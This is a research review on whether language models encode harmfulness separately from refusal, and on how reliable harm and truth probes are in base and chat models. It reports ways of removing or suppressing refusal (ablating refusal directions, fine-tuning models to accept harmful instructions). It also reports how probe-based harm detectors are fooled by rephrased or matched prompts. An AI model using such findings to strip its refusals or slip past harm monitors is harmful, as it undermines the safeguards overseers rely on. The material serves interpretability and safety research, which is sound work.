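A similar test in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) avoids the ambiguity. It asked S1.1-7B, a model trained for reasoning, to help classify a request as safe or unsafe. Steering against a "compliance" direction made the model refuse with "I cannot assist", while steering against a "perceived harmfulness" direction made it answer that the request was safe.

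### How far apart are the two directions?

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which makes them nearly perpendicular, but the value depends heavily on where one measures it.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged between layers 20 and 28. The pattern of separation also appeared in chat models from five families. A researcher who measured only the middle layers, where the two concepts largely share a direction, might therefore conclude that they are the same concept.

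Token position matters at least as much. In both studies, the harmfulness direction comes from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it, so some of the low similarity may come from position alone, as with the base and chat refusal directions. Chua and colleagues partly address this by computing a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging over the same 32 tokens for both concepts. In the late layers, these two directions were also nearly perpendicular, while each stayed aligned with the prompt direction for the same concept.

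In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on the positions at which they are measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at a later position. When both directions were taken at the instruction, the similarity was 0.977 (after rescaling the activations), because the prompts used to define them overlapped so much. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of separate concepts unless something like the inversion test supports it.

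Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This makes sense if refusals mostly share the same few words, whereas texts about fraud and violence have little wording in common. Even so, the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared were far from identical, although some of their categories had nothing to do with harm. If harmfulness does vary by category, it could be salient for weapons but not for privacy or financial crime, and labels for one type of harm may do little to elicit another.

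### Other evidence from chat models

The inversion test's causal result for harmfulness replicated in only one of two chat models. Reblitz-Richardson added a harmfulness direction to each model and counted how many answers flipped. In Qwen 2.5 14B, 33% flipped. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did in a rerun that matched the size of the intervention and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones. In that rerun, the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "safe".

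Fine-tuning can also separate refusal from harmfulness. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but their internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. Something similar seems to happen across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a single harmfulness direction both as a probe, to test whether harm is decodable, and for steering, to test whether the direction changes refusal. As its title states, it attributes safety failures in languages that are rare on the web to a failure to act on harm rather than a failure to represent it.

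Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, reached a related conclusion by deleting weights instead of changing activations. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely the model would be to produce harmful replies if that weight were zero. They zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful replies, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful writing. The models could still recognise harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. Deleting the weights for refusal left harmful writing intact.

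The edited models also tended to refuse when the researchers asked them to detect or explain harm. They could largely do both, but only after the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply for them. Anyone judging by the raw replies alone would have mistaken these refusals for a sign that the models no longer understood harm.

A chat model's refusals can still depend on harmfulness even if the two are encoded separately. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo 3 7B Instruct with 42 pairs of matched requests, such as embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. Copying activations from one request in a pair into the other changed the model's refusal signal. Copying only the harmfulness direction reproduced about 33% of that effect. Copying up to 16 directions related to morality reproduced only 24%, although it reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments.

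This suggests that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on a fairly narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge. But the evidence is thin. It comes from 42 pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson's confidence interval for the contrast between refusal and judgment included zero. The result also differed in Llama 3.1 8B, where moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgment.

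### Tests in base models

Zhao and colleagues chose chat models because people use them in practice. Their separation result is therefore not direct evidence about base models, and none of the replications above included the four-group comparison or the inversion test on a base model.

The four-group comparison would be possible in principle. Harmful prompts that the model accepts would be easy to find, since base models in an assistant dialogue refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 steering experiment. Harmless prompts that the model refuses would be scarce. At a refusal rate of 3%, a researcher would need about 3,300 harmless prompts to collect 100 refused ones.

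In an earlier paper, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether base models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. They trained simple classifiers on the last-token activations of base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious questions from normal ones with more than 95% accuracy on held-out examples, and they were about as accurate on base models as on chat models.

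Zhou and colleagues then decoded the activations of the middle layers into words. In Llama 2 7B Chat, malicious questions led to negative words and normal questions to positive ones. Later layers turned these words into the opening of a refusal or an answer. In the base model, both kinds of question led to the same neutral words, such as "answer". On this evidence, the base model distinguishes harmful questions from normal ones but has not connected that distinction to refusing. But the researchers gave the base model the questions alone, without a dialogue, and base models refuse more often inside a dialogue with an assistant, so the prompt may partly explain the missing connection.

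Zhou and colleagues' result holds on held-out examples, which matters because a probe's accuracy on its training examples can be misleading. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them about topics that are politically sensitive in China. The probes were 100% accurate on these prompts even when Frank shuffled the labels at random, because 48 points in 4,096 dimensions are easy to separate however they are labeled. On held-out prompts, probes trained on the real labels were 73 to 100% accurate, while those trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate.

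It is less clear that their classifiers detected harm. The malicious questions came from safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two sets probably also differ in topic and style. Zhou and colleagues note that accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, and take this as proof that the classifiers were not overfitting. But at that stage the last token's activation holds information only about that token, which may be just a question mark. The classifiers could therefore still have relied on vocabulary in later layers.

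Reblitz-Richardson compared the OLMo 3 base model with its chat version more directly. In the base model, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, measured just before the reply, had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. This is above 0.070, the threshold for the top 5% of comparable random directions, so the base model has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The precursor doesn't look like a refusal mechanism that was still forming, because its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, even as it settled into its final form.

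Directions for moral content were much more stable. Their cosine similarity with their final form was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson compares this 0.999 with the 0.155 for refusal, which overstates the contrast because only the refusal figure spans the change from base to chat model. A fairer comparison uses the moral directions' similarity after supervised fine-tuning, which was 0.757, still much higher than the figure for refusal.

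The comparison has two further problems. The base model's "refusal" direction comes from harmful and harmless requests, so in a model that seldom refuses, it may be a harmfulness direction instead. It also comes from a template token, which the base model has probably seen rarely, whereas the moral directions come from ordinary text. However, a LessWrong report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steer the chat model, but only modestly.

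Orgad and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a base model is organised like the chat model trained from it. In most of the base models they tested, they could not remove the ability to write harmful text without a proportionate loss of general ability. The Qwen base models were an exception, but these already refused some requests. In OLMo 3, harmful writing became separable beyond the effect of refusal only after the developers trained the model to prefer good replies over bad ones. These results concern writing harmful text rather than recognising it, but they show that safety training can create a separation that did not exist before.

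### Why evidence about refusal doesn't carry over to harm

A toy model can illustrate what the steering experiments measure. Let h be a language model's internal representation of harm, equal to 1 for a bomb request and 0 for a cake request. Let r = a × h be its refusal signal, and suppose the model refuses when r is above 1. A chat model with a = 2 refuses the bomb request and answers the cake request. A base model with a = 0.2 has the same values of h but answers both requests.

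Adding 3 units to r makes both models refuse everything, but it would do the same in a model that did not represent harm. The experiment therefore measures how r affects the output, not how prominent h is. So showing that a direction can induce refusal in a base model is not evidence that harmfulness is salient in it.

Removing a direction provides slightly more evidence, because the refusals in the 2024 experiment depended on the request. The base models' activations must therefore differ between harmful and harmless requests. The difference could reflect harm itself or vocabulary that goes along with it. It could also be faint, since later layers can amplify a weak signal. At most, these results show that base models have some signal related to harm, not that the signal is salient.

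The inference also fails in the other direction, because a base model could represent harm clearly and have little tendency to refuse, like the second model above. Frank describes a real case with political topics. Probes detected sensitive questions equally well in four chat models, but when asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one produced propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one deflected. Truth also has to be tested separately, since in Llama 3.1 8B, truth directions from the base model carried over to the chat model but the refusal direction did not.

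The distinction also affects how to test the claim with weak labels. The labels "harmful" and "a chat model would refuse this" agree on most prompts. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 test prompts, a student model that has learned only to predict refusal will still score 95% as a judge of harm. An experimenter would have to separately score the 50 prompts where the labels differ to find out which concept the weak labels elicited.

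## Probes for harmfulness in base models, and what they pick up

Researchers usually test whether a base model represents harm by training a probe to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. These probes often score above 95%. They may score this well because the model represents harm, or because the two sets of texts differ in something simpler, such as vocabulary, punctuation or length. Any such difference is a *shortcut cue*, which a probe can use to score well without detecting harm.

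### High scores from 100 examples

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) probed 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each of four model families supplied a base version, a chat version and a chat version with its refusal direction removed. The training data were 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of direct instructions to do harm, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each prompt was represented by the highest value of each activation dimension across all its tokens. The probe direction started as the difference between the harmful and harmless means, and an optimiser then adjusted it to raise its AUROC. The test prompts included three sources that were not used in training.

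| Base model | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.987 | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.987 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 | 71% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 0.982 | 80% |

Probes on the base models did about as well as probes on the others, although the Gemma 3 base model had the lowest AUROC of the 12 models. Removing refusal from the chat models changed the AUROC by at most 0.007, so what the probes detect doesn't depend on a working refusal direction.

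The last column shows how many harmful prompts the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones, which is a stricter test than AUROC. With 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, an average probe here would wrongly flag 100 harmless prompts and catch 80 harmful ones.

The probes also needed few labels. The plain difference-in-means probe stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. If the probes really detect harm, this is good evidence of salience, because it meets the "little supervision" half of the definition.

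A direction fitted on the base model also worked in the chat model in three of the four families. In both Qwen families and Llama 3.2, the base and chat directions were 17° to 39° apart, and using the base direction in the chat model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3 they were 73° apart, and the base direction had an AUROC of 0.922 in the chat model, against 0.979 for the chat model's own direction. Switching to the base direction also reduced the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 75% to 18%.

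Transfer also worked in larger models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on one test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from one of these base models, Llama 3.1 8B, had little effect on the chat model. The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests therefore seems to survive chat training better than the refusal direction does. However, a probe that detected only vocabulary would probably transfer too, since the base model and its successors process the same words.

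### Many directions, none of them dominant

A probe with a high score hasn't necessarily found the one direction along which a model represents harm. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on the highest values across tokens with one based on the last token of the chat template, where Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal. The two directions were 73° apart on average in the same layer, yet each scored above 0.9 on activations extracted by the other's method. After Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction, a new probe fitted on the highest values did about as well as the one fitted before the removal.

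Llorente-Saguer also tested the direction along which harmless prompts vary most, which can be found without any harmful examples. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.665, barely better than the 0.64 average for random directions. Random directions average above 0.5 here because Llorente-Saguer reversed any score below 0.5, so that 0.4 became 0.6.

This is weak evidence against salience, because harmless prompts should vary little in harmfulness. A better test would mix harmful and harmless prompts and look for the main axis of variation among them.

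### Punctuation, authorship and phrasing

All AdvBench prompts end with a full stop, while only about 1 in 1,000 Alpaca prompts has any final punctuation. A classifier that checks only final punctuation separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed final punctuation before fitting the probes. But other studies use the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues took some of their malicious questions from AdvBench, and their classifiers separated malicious from normal questions in base models with over 95% accuracy.

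Zhou and colleagues found another cue while testing whether their classifiers could overfit. They trained classifiers on chat models' activations for only the normal questions, half written by GPT-4 and half by Claude 3 Opus. With random labels, accuracy was mostly near 50%. When the labels showed which model wrote each question, accuracy was about 95%, although the topics were very similar. Claude's questions were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8 for GPT-4's, but Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that length was the cue.

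A probe can therefore separate two sets of harmless questions about as well as it separates malicious questions from normal ones, which strengthens the earlier doubt that these classifiers detected harm.

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also plotted activations with t-SNE, which bears more directly on salience because it doesn't use labels. The method arranges points in two dimensions so that similar ones stay close together. In most chat models, malicious and normal questions formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in base models they did not separate well. A probe trained with labels could find the difference in base models, but it wasn't prominent enough to show up clearly on the plot.

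Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, directly tested whether probes learn harm or cues like these. They first compared probes on chat models with a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequency of words and short phrases. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, reached 94 to 98%.

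The probes did much worse on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and harmless prompts from Alpaca, then tested them on AdvBench. This experiment included base models:

| Model | Accuracy on the training datasets' held-out prompts | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 99.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 99.6% | 34.2% |
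| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 99.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 99.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat | 99.6% | 43.4% |

AdvBench contains only malicious prompts, so 33.1% means the probe caught a third of them. This is a serious failure for a detector, but it doesn't show that the probe ranks prompts worse than chance. A probe could score most AdvBench prompts above most harmless ones and still miss them because its threshold is too high. Llorente-Saguer's probes may have done so much better on new datasets partly because they were measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Their AUROC was at least 0.94 in every base model.

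To find out which cues the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes on three chat models flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83 to 100% of it correctly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of malicious prompts. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

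The test is harsh because the labels fitted both "this is harmful" and "this is phrased like a prompt from a safety dataset", so training did not penalize the probes for relying on phrasing. But probes are supposed to find a salient concept even when the labels are imperfect. If harm had been much more prominent than phrasing in the activations, the probes should have relied more on harm.

Wang and colleagues argue that the chat models understand harm but the probes don't use this knowledge. When asked directly, the models classified 96.5 to 100% of the original test prompts correctly. But the researchers don't report the models' accuracy on the cleaned prompts, so the models' answers might depend on some of the same cues.

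### An untrained network scores about 0.9

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so if a probe scores well on it, the score must come from differences between the texts. Maruyama and Pace used this control in the LessWrong report on OLMo from the previous section, which covers 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from initialisation to the finished chat model. They took harmful prompts in seven categories from BeaverTails, with 1,000 training prompts per category, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. At each checkpoint they computed a difference in means in the same layer.

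Near initialisation, these probes already had an AUROC of about 0.9. Maruyama and Pace suspect that the probes were picking up individual tokens, and a simplified calculation shows why this would work. An untrained network gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector. Random vectors in a large space are almost perpendicular: with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two of them is typically about 0.016. If the untrained layers do little more than mix the vectors of the tokens in a prompt, the activation is roughly

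x ≈ Σ cₜeₜ,

where eₜ is the vector of token t and cₜ is the number of times it occurs. The difference in means is then

θ ≈ Σ (aₜ − bₜ)eₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ are the average counts of the token in harmful and harmless prompts. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, the probe's score θᵀx is roughly proportional to

Σ cₜ(aₜ − bₜ).

Each token thus raises the score if it is more common in harmful prompts and lowers it if it is more common in harmless ones. The probe is therefore a word-count classifier, much like Naive Bayes. The network provides only a distinct vector for each token, and all the information about harm comes from the labels.

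Maruyama and Pace then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. In some categories, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near its ceiling even at initialisation, so the paraphrasing must have left other cues in place.

The cleanest test used the matched prompts from Wang and colleagues, in which harmful and harmless versions share a sentence structure. The untrained network scored near chance on these, and scores rose more steadily during training. This is good evidence that pretraining teaches the model something that helps detect harm, though it may be fairly simple, such as that "bomb" is closer in meaning to "weapon" than to "bread". With the rephrased harmless prompts, whose structure differed from that of the harmful ones, high scores reappeared early in training.

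### Shuffled labels, steering and a truth probe

Maruyama and Pace also randomly shuffled the training labels 20 times and tested the resulting directions on the true labels. The mean AUROC was 0.512, so on average the method doesn't produce high scores without informative labels. But individual runs varied much more at later checkpoints, and some scored high or low by chance.

This variation is indirect evidence of salience. Chance differences between class averages tend to be largest along the directions in which activations vary most, as with text length in the invented example. If some of these directions separate the real classes, the difference between the classes probably accounts for a sizeable share of the variance, which is what Marks and Tegmark mean by salience. But the classes come from two different datasets, so the prominent feature may be dataset style rather than harm.

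The steering results also show that a probe can score highly long before its direction is useful for steering. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model's activations and measured how often it refused a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, it refused about 31% of them. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent, and scaling them down did not give reliable control over refusals. The directions began to change the refusal rate predictably from about step 100,000, and those taken after chat training worked much better.

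Steering towards harm sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, but steering away from it reduced refusals only modestly. This fits the earlier evidence that harm is only one input to refusal.

The seven categories did not share a single direction. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together throughout training, while privacy was the clearest outlier. This supports the earlier worry that labels for one kind of harm may do little to elicit another. But part of this pattern already appeared in the untrained network, so shared vocabulary probably explains some of it.

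For contrast, Maruyama and Pace trained a truth probe on statements about cities. Its score started well below its ceiling and rose quickly during pretraining. The harm probe's higher score on the untrained network doesn't show that harm is more salient than truth, because an untrained network knows nothing about either. Maruyama and Pace think the difference more likely comes from the datasets. In the city statements, true and false versions can use the same words in different combinations ("Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan"), so word counts help much less. They did not test the truth probe on a new dataset, so its later scores may also partly reflect shortcut cues.

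### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos used XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The same alarming words occur in both groups, which makes word counts less useful for telling them apart. For example, XSTest pairs the question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos trained probes on some types of prompt and tested them on others. As a baseline, Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts, using counts of words or short sequences of letters.

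On XSTest, probes on the four base models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. This is probably the strongest evidence here that base models represent something about harm beyond the words of a prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from a concept of harm. A pretrained model already represents "person" and "neighbour" as related, while a text-only classifier trained on a few hundred prompts lacks that information. Comparing the probes with a baseline that uses word meanings but ignores word order would be fairer, and would show whether the model combines "kill" and "person" into something dangerous.

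The advantage was less consistent on a second set of 2,474 prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training. The probes beat the text-only baseline by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. They also flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Harm is therefore at least partly decodable in base models. Pretraining improves the probes on matched prompts, and on XSTest they clearly beat word counts. But a raw AUROC of 0.98 is weak evidence of how prominent harm is, because most of the distance from 0.5 can come from differences between the datasets. The margin over a text-only classifier or an untrained network is more informative. Llorente-Saguer's study had neither control, so we can't calculate this margin for its 12 models.

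### Toxic comments and toxic training text

Harmful requests are a slightly unnatural test for a base model, which learns mostly from web text and is not trained as an assistant. Rude and hateful comments are closer to that text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 medium, an early base model, using 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out comments, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of toxic comments. If they were rare, a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would also score well.

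The tokens closest to the probe's direction were mostly swear words, so this probe too may have relied largely on vocabulary. But the direction did affect the model's writing. Lee and colleagues subtracted it from the last layer while GPT-2 continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

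How easily toxicity can be read from a base model also depends on its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining models of about one billion parameters with the OLMo design. They trained every model on the same amount of C4, a filtered web dataset, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, in amounts from 0 to 25%.

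They expected more toxic text to give toxicity a more distinct direction, because of an experiment with a toy transformer. The toy model had to fit 12 features into only 4 dimensions, so their directions had to overlap. Li and colleagues defined the *entanglement* of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another feature's direction or its opposite. When a feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. It fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of the feature.

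Li and colleagues trained a separate toxicity probe on every attention head in the larger models. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The probes used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset that focuses on implicit hate speech, so they should be less able to rely on obvious slurs than with ordinary comments. Average probe accuracy was slightly higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained only on C4, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy.

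The models differed much more under steering. Without steering, the model with 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts than the C4 model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Weak steering reduced these scores to 16.3 and 36.3, and made both models slightly worse at predicting general text, by similar amounts. Steering was less effective in models with more than 10% 4chan text, but still more effective than in the C4 model.

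The experiment is valuable because the researchers controlled the pretraining text, which most studies of base models cannot do. But the models given 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. A comparison with the same amount of harmless forum text would show whether toxicity itself made the difference. The statistical test for the probes compared attention heads within models. Heads in the same model are not independent, so we should probably be less certain than the test suggests that a newly trained pair of models would show the same gap.

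If the effect is real, salience depends partly on how developers choose their training data. Filtering toxic text makes a base model less likely to write it, but may also make toxicity harder to find and steer inside the model. Results from a model trained on loosely filtered web text may therefore not hold for one whose developers removed most of the harmful material.

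## Probes for truth in base models, and how far they carry over

Truth probes largely avoid the worst problem of harm probes, because a statement's vocabulary indicates much less about whether it is true than about whether it is harmful. Their main weakness is that truth usually correlates with several other properties of a statement, such as being plausible or widely believed.

### Building a truth probe

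Researchers usually build truth probes from true and false statements that follow a template. Much of the later work follows the pattern set by Marks and Tegmark, who wrote statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". In the city statements, each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was a right answer, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than false. A classifier that uses only word counts should therefore do little better than chance.

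One experiment tested where in a statement to read a model's activations. The prompt gave the base model Llama 2 13B a few statements labelled true or false, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. Single activations were then replaced with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. This changed the model's verdict when the replaced activation was at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the answer. The activations at the end of the statement probably summarise the whole claim, so the probes read the activation at the full stop.

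The information in a model's activations limits the accuracy of any probe. Suppose the activations contain information about whether a statement is true for only a share k of the statements in a balanced test. Even a perfect probe then classifies only k + (1 − k)/2 of the statements correctly, which is 80% when k is 0.6. But a poor probe could also score 80% on a model whose activations contain this information for every statement, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine k.

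### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on some topics and tested them on others, using three Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence of a signal more general than either topic.

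Probes transferred less well in the 7B model, where the number statements grouped by surface features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Both sets separated in the same direction only in the 70B model.

A base model learns to predict likely text, so a supposed truth probe might only detect whether a statement is probable. The truth of the Spanish statements correlated at 0.95 with the probability Llama 2 70B gave them, and the truth of the negated versions correlated at −0.89. Negation reverses the correlation because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark trained control probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the plain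 Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where probable statements tend to be false. The truth probes must therefore use something besides probability.

A large steering effect is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false Spanish statements and measured how far this moved the model's true-or-false output towards its usual output on true ones. In the 13B model, the difference in means between true and false statements in a set of city statements and their negations moved it 85% of the way. A direction from logistic regression on the same data moved it only 33%, although the two probes classified about equally well. The difference in means between the likely and unlikely text moved it 70%, despite making a poor truth probe.

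### Truth directions before and after chat training

Du and colleagues used six sets of statements to compare Llama 3.1 8B with its instruct version. They trained each probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth, so every score is for a topic the probe wasn't trained on.

| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
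| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the instruct model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% and the instruct model's own probe averaged 92.7%. The base model's truth direction also worked about as well as the instruct model's own for switching the instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", but the base model's refusal direction had little effect on that model.

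Mistral 7B gave similar results, with base-model scores between 75% and 99%. But Du and colleagues dropped a fine-tuned version of Mistral from the probe experiment because it scored no better than guessing. Further training therefore doesn't always leave a usable truth signal.

The same probe can work better after chat training. On the city statements, the base model's probe had an accuracy of 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on the instruct model. Chat training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or only shifted both groups relative to its threshold. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but Du and colleagues report accuracy.

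It is also unclear how they prompted the models. In the main text, they describe computing the directions with four labelled examples in the prompt, but in the appendix they describe using bare statements. The difference could matter because labelled examples prompt the model to judge truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) put the question "Is the following correct?" before statements they gave to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For simple facts, this produced truth directions almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. A truth direction that appears only when the model is prompted for a judgement would be weaker evidence that truth stands out in ordinary text.

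### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier probing methods and found that the methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Their experiments used the base model LLaMA 30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Adding "not" to the statements lowered accuracy by roughly 20%.

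Marks and Tegmark suggest that such probes partly detect *close association*. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link two closely associated places, but only the first is true. If the training statements contain no negations, truth and association fit the labels equally well.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, account for this with two dimensions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A simple version of their model writes the activation as

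x ≈ μ + τg + τpa,

where μ is an average activation, g is a general truth direction, and a is a direction whose sign flips under negation, as association would. The difference in means over plain statements is then 2(g + a). A negated statement, measured from μ, has a score on this probe of

τ(g − a) · 2(g + a) = 2τ(|g|² − |a|²).

If g is longer than a, the probe also works on negated statements. If g and a are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and if a is longer, it systematically gets them wrong. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels a and leaves 2g.

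Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. The general direction dominated in the middle layers, where the probe also worked on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in the base model Llama 2 13B, so the pattern isn't only a product of chat training.

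*Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier that uses both dimensions. But evidence from Poulis and colleagues suggests that the need for a second dimension mostly disappears in later layers.

This weakens Du and colleagues' result. Their Llama probes came from layer 12, and the six topics in the table contain mainly plain statements. If the two papers number layers the same way, association was as strong as truth at that layer, at least in the instruct model. The base model's probe may therefore have carried over partly because association did. Du and colleagues used negated statements about cities and Spanish words in other experiments, and testing the probes on those would help show whether this is the case.

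### One truth direction or many?

Other studies train probes to detect when a model's own answers are correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested many question-answering datasets and found that probes trained on one generally failed on the others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with seven datasets and three chat models. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions, which had a similarity above 0.7, and each probe worked well on the other's dataset. Probes trained on six of the datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh.

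Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probes generalised well when trained on more than 40 datasets, but lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data when trained on only one.

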